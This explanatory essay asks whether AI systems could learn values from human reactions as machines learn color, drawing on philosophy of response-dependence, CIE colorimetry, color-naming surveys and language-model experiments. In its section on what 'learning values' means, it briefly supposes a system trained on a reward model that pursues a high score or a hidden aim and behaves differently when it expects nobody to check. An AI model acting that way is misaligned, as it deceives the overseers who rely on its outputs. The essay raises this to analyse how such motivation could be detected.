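# Color and other response-dependent concepts as a model for learning values

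## The argument from color to values

Color is philosophy's standard example of a quality that depends on the creatures who perceive it. A ripe tomato, a ruby and the glowing ring of an electric stove are all red, though physically they have little in common. The tomato contains a pigment that absorbs most of the shorter wavelengths of visible light, while the stove ring glows because it is hot. A phone screen can show a convincing red tomato without containing any tomato pigment. A physicist could write down which mixtures of wavelengths count as red, but only by working from measurements of human vision, because without them there would be no reason to draw the boundary where people draw it. Yet ordinary software can tell red things from the rest because it relies on the responses of people who matched colors in laboratories and named the colors in pictures.

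Some philosophers hold that values are like colors in this respect, and that what makes an act cruel or an outcome good depends at least partly on how people respond to it. If they are right, artificial intelligence (AI) systems could perhaps learn values from human reactions without anyone defining the good, just as machines learned color without anyone defining red for them in physical terms.

### Secondary qualities and the response schema

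The English philosopher John Locke named the underlying distinction, between primary and secondary qualities, in the seventeenth century. A primary quality, such as shape or number, belongs to a thing regardless of what anyone perceives. Color, taste, smell and sound are secondary qualities, which Locke called "powers to produce various sensations in us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*). Locke placed these powers in the objects, so color does not exist only in the mind. A tomato in a closed refrigerator still has the power to look red to someone who opens the door.

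In the eighteenth century, David Hume compared vice and virtue to sounds, colors, heat and cold. He wavered over what the comparison meant. In one place he located all of these in the mind, but in another he equated virtue with the power to produce love or pride.

The modern term is Mark Johnston's. He coined "response-dependence" in 1989, in a paper called "Dispositional Theories of Value", so philosophers had the word for use on values from the start. A response-dependent concept is one tied by its meaning to the responses of certain subjects under certain conditions. Philosophers usually write the tie as a schema with three blanks:

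x is F if and only if x would produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.

For red, R is the experience of a thing's looking red, and S is people with normal color vision who are paying attention. For C, we can use the philosopher Crispin Wright's list of conditions, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*: the surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. (Wright uses the judgment that the thing is red as R, instead of the visual experience, and he devised tests for whether a concept has this form.) S must be restricted because otherwise a color-blind viewer's answer would count against everyone else's, and C because otherwise a white shirt would become red whenever its owner stepped into a photographer's darkroom.

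A concept can fit the wording of the schema without being response-dependent. For example, a shape is circular if and only if perfect detectors of circles, in perfect conditions for detecting circles, would believe it circular. This is true only because the description of the subjects already contains the idea of getting circles right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a genuine case has to specify the subjects and conditions in some other way. Wright's daylight and normal eyesight more or less meet this requirement, but an account of goodness would fail it if S were "people whose values are correct."

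The schema also allows silly theories. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a theory that makes the wrongness of an act depend on whether J. Edgar Hoover, just out of bed, would snicker at it. Calling values response-dependent tells us very little until someone specifies whose responses matter, which responses, and under what conditions.

### Why the comparison matters for AI

The old comparison has a new use because of a claim that human value is complex and fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues that no short description covers what people value, and that a future shaped by an almost complete description could still lack nearly everything worth having. Suppose someone describes a good future to a very powerful machine but forgets to mention boredom. The machine might fill the universe with one pleasant moment, repeated over and over. If the description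 left out consciousness, there might be nobody to enjoy anything.

Katja Grace, who also works on AI risk, had doubts about this. She noted that the illustrations all involve a person writing a definition by hand, which would work badly for faces too. Someone defining a human face could easily forget that it has nostrils, while a system that has learned from many examples makes different errors and mostly produces things that look like faces. She expected a system that learned "human flourishing" from many scenarios to come much closer to human values than a written definition would, though not to get them exactly right. She thought the remaining error need not be fatal if people can keep correcting AI systems faster than those systems gain influence.

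The usual answer to Grace is that "close" is ambiguous. Two outcomes that seem close to a person may lie far apart in a network's internal representation, and a small error matters more when a machine searches hard for whatever scores best. Her main observation, that people can convey by example what they cannot define, still holds.

Moral wrongs, like red things, are so varied that hand-written definitions look hopeless. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists lying, stealing, hoarding, polluting, vandalizing and many other acts, and asks what they have in common except that people frown on them. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of moral properties. It is more open to dispute than the physical variety of red things, because a utilitarian can answer that all these acts tend to make lives go worse, whereas nobody has a comparable account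 of what tomatoes and stove rings have in common that doesn't refer to vision.

Developers already train language models on human reactions, chiefly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hired annotators compare or rank a model's outputs, and the developers use the combined rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The purpose of the annotators' reactions is not obvious, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators may have. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may have some authority to decide, as representatives of the public. Or they may supply evidence, either about a fact (is this output true?) or about what a community believes or prefers (does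 it break the community's standards of offensiveness?).

A whole community could misjudge a shape, so evidence about what looks circular to people is distinct from evidence about what is circular. With red, the two kinds of evidence are almost the same, as long as viewers and lighting are normal. The comparison is attractive because, if values work like color, a good enough model of human reactions is also a model of value. If values work like shape, the same model describes only people's opinions about value, which could be wrong.

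### The argument in steps

We found no published version of the whole argument, though one may well exist. This section reconstructs the argument from published parts.

1. Color is response-dependent.
2. Machines learn color from human responses, and learn it well.
3. They can do so because color is response-dependent.
4. Values are response-dependent in the same way.

Conclusion: machines can learn values from human reactions.

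The most similar published arguments reach a similar conclusion in different ways. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that an artificial system could learn to detect ethically relevant features of situations without having human feelings. He uses language as his model. Infants learn grammar from the speech around them with little instruction, and a translation program could choose "the snows of yesteryear" over "the snows of previous years" without feeling nostalgia. The online essay *Value learning for moral essentialists* describes the aim as connecting a machine to moral judgment in the way humans are connected to it. A machine that had only memorized the rules people follow would become outdated when the rules changed, while one that had learned the dispositions behind the judgments might become an abolitionist if someone sent it back to the 1700s.

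Premise 1 is the least troublesome because it concerns only the concept of red and leaves open what redness is. The philosopher Philip Pettit, for instance, holds that the concept picks out whichever property evokes red sensations in normal observers under normal circumstances, and he can stay neutral on what physics will find that property to be. Premise 2 is empirical.

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. Machines also learn faces and circles from human examples, and a face has its eyes and nose whether or not anyone recognizes it. So machines can learn a concept this way even if it isn't response-dependent. Color also has other advantages that might be enough to explain the success. People with normal vision mostly agree about it, labeling a color takes almost no effort, and color experience varies along only a few dimensions. If those advantages made color easy to learn, the conclusion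 depends on whether values share them, and premise 4 could be true without giving the conclusion much support.

Response-dependence does add a guarantee about the teacher. People who label circles could all be wrong about a shape, but there is no fact about a thing's redness beyond how it looks to normal viewers in good light, so a machine that learns their responses has no further fact to get wrong. This bears on a complaint in Sharadin's *Morality first?* (2024). He writes that because RLHF relies on people judging value correctly, it yields a machine that people can teach to think whatever they like about morality. He contrasts a device that actually weighs things with one that can acquire an arbitrary view about their mass. The contrast is fair if value resembles mass. If value resembles color, the only standard is the response of a suitable observer, and the complaint loses much of its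 force. It keeps some force because an annotator working late on a tiring afternoon may not be a suitable observer in suitable conditions.

So the argument depends heavily on premise 4, particularly on the words "in the same way". McGinn, in *Primary and Secondary Values*, would accept the premise for only some values. He thinks morality has two layers: the badness of pain or of breaking a promise is like the roundness of an apple, while the virtue of chastity or monogamy is like its redness. If so, human reactions would determine the second layer but only be evidence about the first, and a machine trained on those reactions would have no obvious way to tell which values belonged to which layer.

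In *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, Jaffro objects to the word "response" because a responsible person appreciates a value in the light of many moral considerations, whereas nobody weighs considerations to see a tomato as red. The objection seems right about deliberate moral judgment but less obviously right about a flash of disgust at cruelty, so the argument from color will look better or worse depending on which of these a defender uses as the response R.

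Millgram raises a third objection, in verse, in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*. A coat of paint changes a thing's color by changing how it looks. If values were secondary qualities, there should be a similar way to change a thing's value. A flattering description of a bad act changes how people respond to it, but most people would say the act is still as bad as before. The defender can reasonably reply that the description spoils the conditions C, as a red lamp does for color, but must then say which conditions are right for moral judgment, as daylight is for judging color.

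For color, the subjects whose responses count, S, are the onlookers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton ties value to different subjects. A universe of rocks would contain nothing good or bad, he says, because nothing matters to a rock. Things do matter to rats, and veterinarians learn what matters to them by watching which situations they prefer. On this view, value depends on the creature whose life is going well or badly, and an onlooker can be mistaken about that life. Railton therefore rejects settling ethics for AI by "opinion sampling". Average moral opinion was very different two or three centuries ago, and people now think that some of the change was improvement.

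Even a person's own reactions may not settle what that person values. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* treats the brain's feeling of reward as evidence from which people learn their values, much as they learn ordinary facts, and not as the values themselves. If so, reactions indicate values the way thermometer readings indicate temperature. A machine could still learn from them, but without the guarantee color seemed to offer that reactions settle the matter.

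### What "learning values" can mean

Suppose the conclusion is true. It still covers several achievements of very different difficulty.

The easiest task is predicting human verdicts. A system can do this if it can say what people would think of cases like those it was trained on. This task is the nearest counterpart to naming the color of a shirt in a photograph.

Staying accurate is harder, because a system that does well on familiar cases may fail on a technology or a way of life that no annotator has met. It may also fail when another program searches for outputs that the system will score highly, since such a search tends to find the system's mistakes. If human responses settle what is valuable, as the argument from color assumes, then a new case has an answer too, in the responses people would have to it. But the premises do not settle whether a machine trained on old cases can work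 out that answer.

Learning what people value is different from being moved by it. A swindler may understand exactly what his victims care about. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, by Sotala, describes a value-learning AI as one that learns human values and then tries to act according to them. The argument from color applies only to the learning. A sorting machine that never mistakes a green tomato for a red one has no preference for red tomatoes. The difference between learning and motivation may be even easier to overlook with values, because people's responses to what they value often include a motive to act. The philosopher David Lewis held that valuing is a favorable attitude, not just a belief. A machine can predict that attitude in people without having it. Railton thinks that an artificial system could give other people's goals intrinsic weight in its decisions without having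 human feelings, but giving those goals weight is a further step after detecting them.

One might try to close the gap by making the learned predictor of human approval the machine's own goal. Training against a reward model attempts something like this. But training selects for outputs, and a system may produce approved outputs because it aims at what people value, because it aims at a high score, or because it has some other aim that happened to lead to the same outputs. These systems could all do equally well on a test of moral verdicts. Evidence about motivation has to come from studying the internal processes that produce a system's choices, or from situations in which the aims lead to different actions, such as when the system can foresee that people would object and has reason to think that nobody will check.

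## How human color responses become a measurable standard

Two paint factories on different continents can produce the same shade without exchanging samples because both can describe it in a shared system of numbers. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE, from its French name) adopted the core of that system in 1931. This core is a table describing the standard observer, an imaginary person whose color matches are an average of those that seventeen people made in and near London in the 1920s. In the response schema, the table gives engineers definite subjects S and conditions C to calculate with.

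### Three numbers from a spectrum

The light coming off a tomato is a mixture of wavelengths. A spectrum records how much power the light has at each wavelength, from about 400 nanometers (billionths of a meter) at the violet end of human vision to about 700 at the red end. A reading every 5 nanometers gives a list of 61 numbers.

The eye reduces this list to three entries. Daytime color vision depends on three types of light-sensitive cell, the L, M and S cones, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. (The S cones are unrelated to the subjects S.) Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, describe a cone as a photon counter. Wavelength affects the chance that a cone absorbs a photon, but every absorbed photon has the same effect. A single cone type therefore cannot distinguish a change of color from a change of brightness, and people see color only because the visual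 system compares the responses of the three types.

Physically different lights can produce the same three totals and so look the same. Color scientists call such lights metamers. A simplified example shows how this happens. It uses illustrative numbers and divides the spectrum into only four bands, whereas real cones have smooth sensitivity curves.

| | Band 1 (shortest) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 (longest) |
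|---|---|---|---|---|
| L cone sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| M cone sensitivity | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| S cone sensitivity | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Light A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Light B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the light in each band by a cone's sensitivity to that band, then adding the results, gives the cone's total. Light A gives the L cones (0 × 5) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 5) + (1 × 7) = 22. Light B gives them (0 × 6) + (1 × 3) + (2 × 9) + (1 × 1) = 22. Both lights give the M cones 15 and the S cones 15. Light A has seven times as much power as light B in the longest band, but this eye cannot tell them apart. Phone screens rely on this to reproduce colors with red, green and blue lights, which only have to match the three cone totals.

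Whether two lights are metamers depends on the eye. If we raise the L cones' sensitivity to band 2 from 1 to 2, their response is 27 to light A and 25 to light B, so the lights no longer match. Someone with no L cones would still accept the original match, and others too. For example, changing the 7 in light A to a 1 affects only the L cones, so this person wouldn't notice.

### The matching experiments

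In the 1920s researchers could not measure the sensitivities of human cones directly, but they could find out which lights looked alike to people. W. D. Wright (not the philosopher Crispin Wright) did this with ten observers at Imperial College, and John Guild did it with seven at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Broadbent's *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard* reconstructs their work and how their results became the standard.

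Wright's observers looked at a patch about 2 degrees across, roughly the width of two fingernails at arm's length. One half showed light of a single wavelength. The other half showed a mixture of red, green and blue lights (the primaries), each independently adjustable. Wright recorded the amounts of the three primaries at which the halves looked the same. The response R was only a judgment that two things look alike, which is simpler than judging whether something looks red and doesn't require naming a color.

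Most single-wavelength lights are too vivid for any mixture of the primaries to match. A pure blue-green, for instance, matches a blend of the blue and green primaries only after the observer adds some of the red primary to the blue-green itself. Researchers record this as a negative amount of red.

Guild used colored filters to make his primaries, took measurements at 36 wavelengths, and drew curves to fill in the rest. He finished before Wright but didn't publish until 1931, after he had converted both sets of results to the same primaries and noticed that Wright's were almost identical to his own.

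Wright's observers agreed much less about white than about single wavelengths. For the same white light, the red share of the matching mixture ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 and the green share from 0.32 to 0.54. The cause was a yellow pigment in the center of the retina, which some people have much more of than others. The pigment acts as a filter that can only dim light of one wavelength but changes the mix of wavelengths in white light. It also dims the primaries by different amounts, but Wright removed most of that effect by using each observer's own matches to a yellow and a blue-green to set the units of the primaries. Some of the close agreement on single wavelengths therefore came from the way he scaled the data.

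A few dozen matches per person were enough because color matching is additive. If light A matches light B and light C matches light D, then A and C together match B and D together. Two matching lights also still match when both become twice as strong. These rules, which the mathematician Hermann Grassmann stated in 1853, have held up well in extensive tests. Since any light is a sum of single wavelengths, a person's matches for single wavelengths predict that person's matches for every other light, so researchers didn't need a new experiment for each spectrum.

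To make a standard, Guild averaged the two sets of results. He drew smooth curves through the points on large charts and moved stray points onto the curves. Nobody published the smoothed figures, so Broadbent had to work backward from the finished standard to recover them. He suspects Guild and his colleagues were in a hurry before the CIE's 1931 meeting.

The 1931 standard observer is flawed because it relies on an older brightness curve that greatly understates how sensitive people are to short wavelengths. The CIE used that curve to reconstruct the absolute amounts of the primaries because Wright and Guild had published only the proportions. Brainard and Stockman report considerable evidence that the standard observer's matches differ from those of an average person. The CIE has since recommended new functions based on estimates of cone sensitivity and on matches by 49 people, but many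 instruments and records still depend on the 1931 table.

The table is a model of human responses, so it can be wrong. Researchers found its errors by measuring people's color matches again.

### From the table to a measured color

A color measurement of a surface combines the table with two physical quantities:

X = ∫ I(λ) R(λ) x̄(λ) dλ

Here λ is wavelength, I(λ) is the power of the illumination at that wavelength, and R(λ) is the surface's reflectance, the fraction of that power it reflects. The last factor, x̄(λ), pronounced "x-bar", is the standard observer's entry for that wavelength. The integral multiplies the three quantities at each wavelength and adds up the products over the visible range, much as in the four-band example. Replacing x̄ with ȳ gives Y, and replacing it with z̄ gives Z. X, Y and Z are the surface's tristimulus values. Two surfaces with the same three values look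 alike to the standard observer under that light.

The functions x̄, ȳ and z̄ are columns of numbers. In the copy on the website Munsell Colour Science for Painters, the entries for 435 nanometers are 0.3285, 0.0168 and 1.6230, so light of that wavelength adds a lot to Z and very little to Y. The CIE produced these numbers by recombining the raw amounts of red, green and blue from the experiments. It did this to remove negative numbers, which were a nuisance in hand calculation, and to make Y track brightness.

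Because the formula includes I(λ), a surface has tristimulus values only under a specified light. Suppose lights A and B came from two fabrics under a lamp with equal power in all four bands. A new lamp with twice as much power in the longest band changes the L cone totals to 29 and 23, so the fabrics no longer match. The CIE therefore publishes standard illuminants, which are tables of power at each wavelength. D65 approximates average daylight, and illuminant A approximates an incandescent bulb.

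Tristimulus values show whether two colors match, but they are a poor guide to how different two colors look, because equal steps in X, Y and Z don't look equally large. For this the CIE introduced a second set of coordinates, CIELAB, in 1976. It divides each tristimulus value by that of white under the same light, takes a cube root (except for very dark colors) and recombines the results into L* for lightness, a* for green to red and b* for blue to yellow. The simplest measure of color difference is the straight-line distance between two colors:

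ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

We can calculate ΔE for the stripes in a photograph of a dress that people argued about online in 2015. *Individual Differences in Colour Perception* gives the average coordinates of the lighter stripes as (63, 1, −20) and of the darker stripes as (41, 2, 23). The differences are 22, 1 and 43, so ΔE is about 48. Under good conditions people start to notice a difference at around 1 or 2 units, so nobody with normal vision would confuse the two kinds of stripe, though people may still disagree about what to call their colors.

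### Putting names to colors

Brainard and Stockman caution that the standard observer's tristimulus values don't directly predict what a color looks like. Two lights that match usually still match when their surroundings change, even though both may look different from before. The standard observer's table also doesn't mark where red stops and orange begins, so researchers have to find that boundary by asking people to name colors.

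In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay claimed that all languages draw their basic color terms from the same eleven categories, which in English are black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray. Their evidence was thin. They had data from twenty languages, most of them represented by a single speaker, and all the speakers lived around San Francisco and knew English.

Researchers conducted the World Color Survey to answer these complaints. They visited speakers of 110 unwritten languages in small, nonindustrial societies, interviewing an average of 24 people per language and choosing monolingual speakers where possible. Each speaker named the colors of 330 chips, shown in a fixed random order. The chips comprised 320 that covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness and ten that ranged from white through gray to black. Speakers then picked out the best examples of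 each basic color term.

Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, tested whether the languages agreed more than they would by chance. They found the center of each color term in CIELAB coordinates and measured its distance from the nearest term in every other language. They then made 1,000 imaginary versions of the survey, rotating each language's terms around the hue circle by a random amount. This kept each language's terms in the same arrangement but destroyed any agreement between languages. The real terms clustered more tightly than those in any imaginary survey. They also lay closer to the terms in Berlin and Kay's mostly industrial languages than they would by chance, so contact with industrial society can't easily explain the agreement. The test depends on earlier measurements of human vision, because CIELAB distances are based on a standard observer.

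Languages tend to center their color terms on the same regions of color space. An average of 153 speakers' term centers fell on each chip where English speakers center a color term, compared with 61 on each of the other chips. Languages differ in how many color terms they have and where the boundaries fall. Most of the surveyed languages use one word for green and blue, and almost all lack separate words for pink and orange. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has one category that covers most of English green and blue, and another that takes in parts of green, yellow and orange, according to *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*. The boundaries also affect memory. Kay and Regier cite experiments in which Berinmo speakers remembered color differences better across their own boundaries than across English ones, while English speakers did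 the opposite.

Speakers of the same language often use different systems for naming colors. *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity* sorted 2,367 of the survey's speakers into three to six such systems and found the same ones in unrelated languages around the world. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, describe a more extreme case among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Hadza speakers had no name for many of the color samples and agreed little about most of the others.

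Specifying S for a word like "red" requires more than testing eyesight. *Colour in Translation* notes that Himba speakers call both red and pink things *serandu*. A machine that learned color words from them should not be marked wrong for doing the same.

### How much normal observers disagree

About one in twelve men of European descent, and far fewer women, have some form of red-green color deficiency. Some of them lack L or M cones. We can leave these people out of S without assuming who sees the right colors, because they confuse lights that most people can tell apart while accepting nearly all the matches that most people make. It is harder to exclude a larger group, the anomalous trichromats, on those grounds. They have three cone types, but the sensitivity of one is shifted toward that of another. They usually discriminate colors less well than average, but they can tell apart some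 pairs of lights that look identical to the standard observer. The standard leaves them out mainly because they are a minority.

Normal eyes also vary. One common genetic difference shifts the sensitivity of the L cones by several nanometers. At 460 nanometers, the yellow pigment in the retina absorbs almost no light in some people and about 94 percent in others. Even so, people generally agree about how blue things are. *Boosting 2-photon vision with adaptive optics* attributes this to later stages of the visual system, which must amplify blue signals enough to offset each person's pigment. The paper infers this amplification from the agreement, but it would explain why people who differed so much on Wright's white light still understand each other's color words.

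They do less well when the question is more exact. Unique green is a green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Hansen (2016), in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, reports that normal observers have placed it anywhere from 490 to 555 nanometers, which is more than a fifth of the visible range. At one end this overlaps with where some people put pure blue, and at the other with where some put pure yellow. In one experiment with 50 people, the choices were:

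| Wavelength chosen as unique green | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 490 nm | 5 |
| 500 nm | 11 |
| 503 nm | 15 |
| 507 nm | 12 |
| 513 nm | 5 |
| 517 nm | 2 |

Fewer than a third of the 50 people chose the most popular light, so most of them would see a trace of blue or yellow in any light we picked as the standard for unique green. Averaging their choices would give a precise wavelength, but it would still be wrong for most of them. Some philosophers conclude, controversially, that colors are relations between things and particular perceivers, since there seems to be no good reason to say that one normal observer is right and another wrong. These differences between observers matter much less for everyday questions, such as whether a lawn is green.

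People disagreed about the colors of the dress in the photograph. In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by ‘the dress’ photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people to describe it in their own words. Blue and black was the answer of 57 percent, while 30 percent said white and gold, 11 percent said blue and brown, and 2 percent said something else. The proportions depend on the sample. White and gold was the answer of 40 percent of the 52 people in *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests*, but only 20 percent of those in *Individual Differences in Colour Perception*. Individuals were more consistent, and only three of the 28 people Lafer-Sousa and colleagues retested a few days later had switched.

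Part of the split may come from asking people to name the colors. In *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other*, Conway describes an experiment in which students gave a wide range of answers when they matched the stripes to color patches, but mostly used one of two descriptions when they had to choose words. His own group's matching data formed three clusters, so naming probably doesn't explain all of the split.

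The usual explanation is that people make different assumptions about the light. The visual system estimates the lighting in a scene and corrects for it, which is why a white shirt looks white both at noon and under a yellowish bulb. The photograph contains few clues about its lighting, and its colors lie along the range of natural daylight, from bluish to yellowish. Lafer-Sousa and Conway (2017), in *#TheDress*, found that people who saw white and gold took the light to be cool, while those who saw blue and black took it to be warm. In the earlier study, when people viewed the dress in a scene with clear lighting, most saw the colors expected under that lighting, whatever they had seen before.

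*Exploring the Determinants of Color Perception Using #Thedress and Its Variants* (Aston, Denisova and colleagues, 2020) reports a demonstration of the real dress with 847 people. Under a bluish and a yellowish lamp together, 46 percent called the dress blue and black, 12 percent called it white and gold, and 42 percent gave other answers. Under a single white lamp, 86 percent called it blue and black, 2 percent called it white and gold, and 12 percent gave other answers. Most of the disagreement therefore came from C, the conditions, though white light did not remove it entirely.

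### What the CIE measured and what it chose

Some of the choices behind the color standard affect its numbers but not which lights match. One is the choice of primaries, which Brainard and Stockman compare to the choice between feet and meters. New primaries change every number in the table. Two others are the decision that equal amounts of the three primaries should match a white with equal power at every wavelength, and the conversion to X, Y and Z.

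Other choices change which lights count as matching. The yellow pigment is densest at the center of the retina, so matches for a 2-degree patch differ slightly from matches for a larger one. In 1964 the CIE adopted a second standard observer for larger patches. The lens of the eye also yellows with age, so a panel of older people would have produced a different table from a panel of students, though neither would have been mistaken. The CIE had to decide whose matches to average and under what conditions, and it could reasonably have decided otherwise.

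Once the CIE had made those decisions, though, it had no control over the answers. No committee could have voted to make two primaries sufficient, to make matching additive, or to make lights A and B look different to an eye with the sensitivities in the example. Similarly, a factory can choose how large a ΔE it will accept before it rejects a batch of paint, but that choice doesn't affect whether its customers will see the difference.

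### What a learner gets from this

The most obvious advantage for a machine that has to learn color is how little information it needs about each patch. Two spectra with the same tristimulus values look the same to the standard observer in the same surroundings, so a system that names patches of color can ignore everything else in the 61 numbers. It then has to divide a three-dimensional space into categories, and the World Color Survey suggests that color categories in different languages cluster in similar parts of that space. Real scenes are harder because the system must also allow for the lighting and surroundings, as people do.

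The responses are also easy to collect. In the survey, about 2,640 speakers were each asked to name 330 chips, for a total of some 870,000 namings, and most took only a word. A matching experiment takes more patience, but because matches are additive, researchers can use a few dozen of them to work out how the same person would match any light.

Finally, researchers can choose suitable observers and lighting without already knowing the sample's color. They can check a lamp with a meter and screen an observer with a standard test for color deficiency before introducing the sample. This gives S and C the independence that a response-dependent concept requires. For example, researchers could put the dress under a white lamp and ask people what they saw without first deciding that it was blue.

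## How machines learn color, and how well

Machines have learned about color from coordinates, text and images. Coordinates are the easiest input, since three numbers describe a patch of color and the machine only has to name it. A system that learns from text may have only sentences in which people mention colors. One that learns from images has to identify an object's color in a photograph despite shadows and reflections.

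### From coordinates to names

A model can learn to name colors by predicting what people call them. Its input is a color patch's coordinates, such as the amounts of red, green and blue a screen uses to display it, and its output is a probability for each possible name. It is trained on the names people typed when they saw the patches.

The best-known data of this kind come from a survey that Randall Munroe ran in 2010 for readers of his webcomic, xkcd. Volunteers typed whatever names they liked for color patches on their own screens, and gave several million answers. Unlike a researcher in a laboratory, Munroe could not control the screens or the room lighting, but much of that variation should average out over so many answers.

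In 2015 Brian McMahan and Matthew Stone used these answers to train a probabilistic model. It gives each name a region of color space with uncertain edges, so a color near an edge has some probability of falling inside. It also estimates how readily people use each name when it applies. The chance that someone will use a name depends on both:

P(name | color) ∝ (probability that the name applies) × (readiness to use it)

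Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "teal" applies to a patch with probability 0.9 and "green" with probability 0.6, but people use "green" four times as readily. Multiplying each probability by how readily people use the word gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "teal" and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for "green". If these are the only candidates, the model predicts that 73 percent of people will say "green" and 27 percent "teal", even though "teal" fits better. A system that only counted answers would treat the most common word as the best fit.

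A related model, COLIBRI, gives each color a degree of membership in 86 overlapping categories. The categories are based on a survey of 2,496 people (Igali and Shamoi, 2026, *Beyond Color Geometry*). The model scores a color for hue, saturation and intensity, then multiplies the scores. A color that scores 0.5 for red hue, 0.8 for high saturation and 1 for medium intensity has a membership of 0.4 in the corresponding category.

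Both models' predictions are least certain near the boundaries between color names, which is hardly a fault because people disagree there too. A more serious weakness is that the same coordinates always produce the same output, whatever surrounds the patch. Given the average coordinates of the lighter stripes in the photograph of the dress, such a model would presumably output some kind of blue. It could not represent the assumptions about lighting that led other viewers to see white.

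### Comparing a language model with a color space

Language models learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in large amounts of text. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. We can test what a model has learned about color by checking whether its vectors for color words stand in the same relations to each other as the colors do. The vector for "red" can't be compared with the color directly, because it has no wavelength or brightness.

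Suppose that in CIELAB, where distance roughly tracks visible difference, red and orange are the closest pair, followed by red and blue, then orange and blue. Suppose that in the language model, red and blue are the most similar pair, perhaps because both often appear in descriptions of flags, followed by red and orange, then orange and blue. Comparing these pairs two at a time to see which is more similar gives three comparisons. The two rankings match on two of them and differ on one. A statistic called Kendall's tau subtracts the number of differences from the number of matches and divides by the total, which gives (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated rankings would give about 0.

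Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, did this with 18 common English color terms. They placed each term in CIELAB by averaging the positions of the color chips that 51 English speakers had given that name. To turn distance into similarity they used the formula

similarity = exp(−0.001 × distance²)

so that two colors 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90, and two colors 50 units apart have a similarity of 0.08. Beyond that, extra distance makes almost no difference, just as yellow doesn't seem much more different from navy than from royal blue. For the language models, they put the color terms into simple sentences about everyday objects, such as a skirt or a fan, and correlated the resulting vectors.

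The match was real but weak. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached a tau of 0.24 in its best layer, so it ordered about 62 percent of the comparisons as CIELAB does, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One layer of another model, RoBERTa, reached 0.33 on color terms presented without a sentence, but the average over all layers in that setup was close to zero, so the high figure may be partly due to picking the best layer. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colors' positions in CIELAB, the correlations were no longer statistically significant. Warm colors matched better than cool ones.

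The result of a second test in the same paper is probably much less impressive than it looks. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a chip's CIELAB coordinates from word vectors. For most of the methods they tried, the share of variation the formula explained was 0.70 to 0.78 higher with the real coordinates than with shuffled ones. But they had built each chip's vector by averaging the vectors of the names people gave that chip. Chips given many of the same names therefore have similar vectors, even if the word vectors are arbitrary. Simple counts of which words occur near each other did almost as well as BERT, which is what we would expect if the human namings accounted for much of the result.

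### Asking language models about similarity

Later models can answer questions, so researchers no longer have to look inside them. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of stimuli are. Colors were given as hex codes, which web designers use. The code FF0000 means full red with no green or blue. Each prompt included three pairs with human ratings, to show the model the scale. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and correlated the averages with human data.

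| Domain | Highest correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Color | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Instrument timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The low figure for consonants partly reflects inconsistency in the human ratings. When Marjieh and colleagues split their raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch. The prompt could also specify pitch, loudness and color by a number or code that closely tracks what people perceive, but nothing comparable exists for the sound of an oboe.

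The color test used only 14 colors, each a light of a single wavelength. When the colors were arranged on a plane so that those GPT-4 rated as similar were close together, they formed the familiar color wheel. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, but the images probably don't explain its advantage over the other models, because that advantage was no larger for color than for pitch.

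They also asked GPT-4 to name the 330 chips of the World Color Survey from their hex codes, choosing from a list of 15 names. They compared its choices with people's using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two ways of sorting the chips agree about which ones belong together. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers, while English speakers in a separate laboratory study scored 0.73 to 0.75 against the same people. GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its usual name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people.

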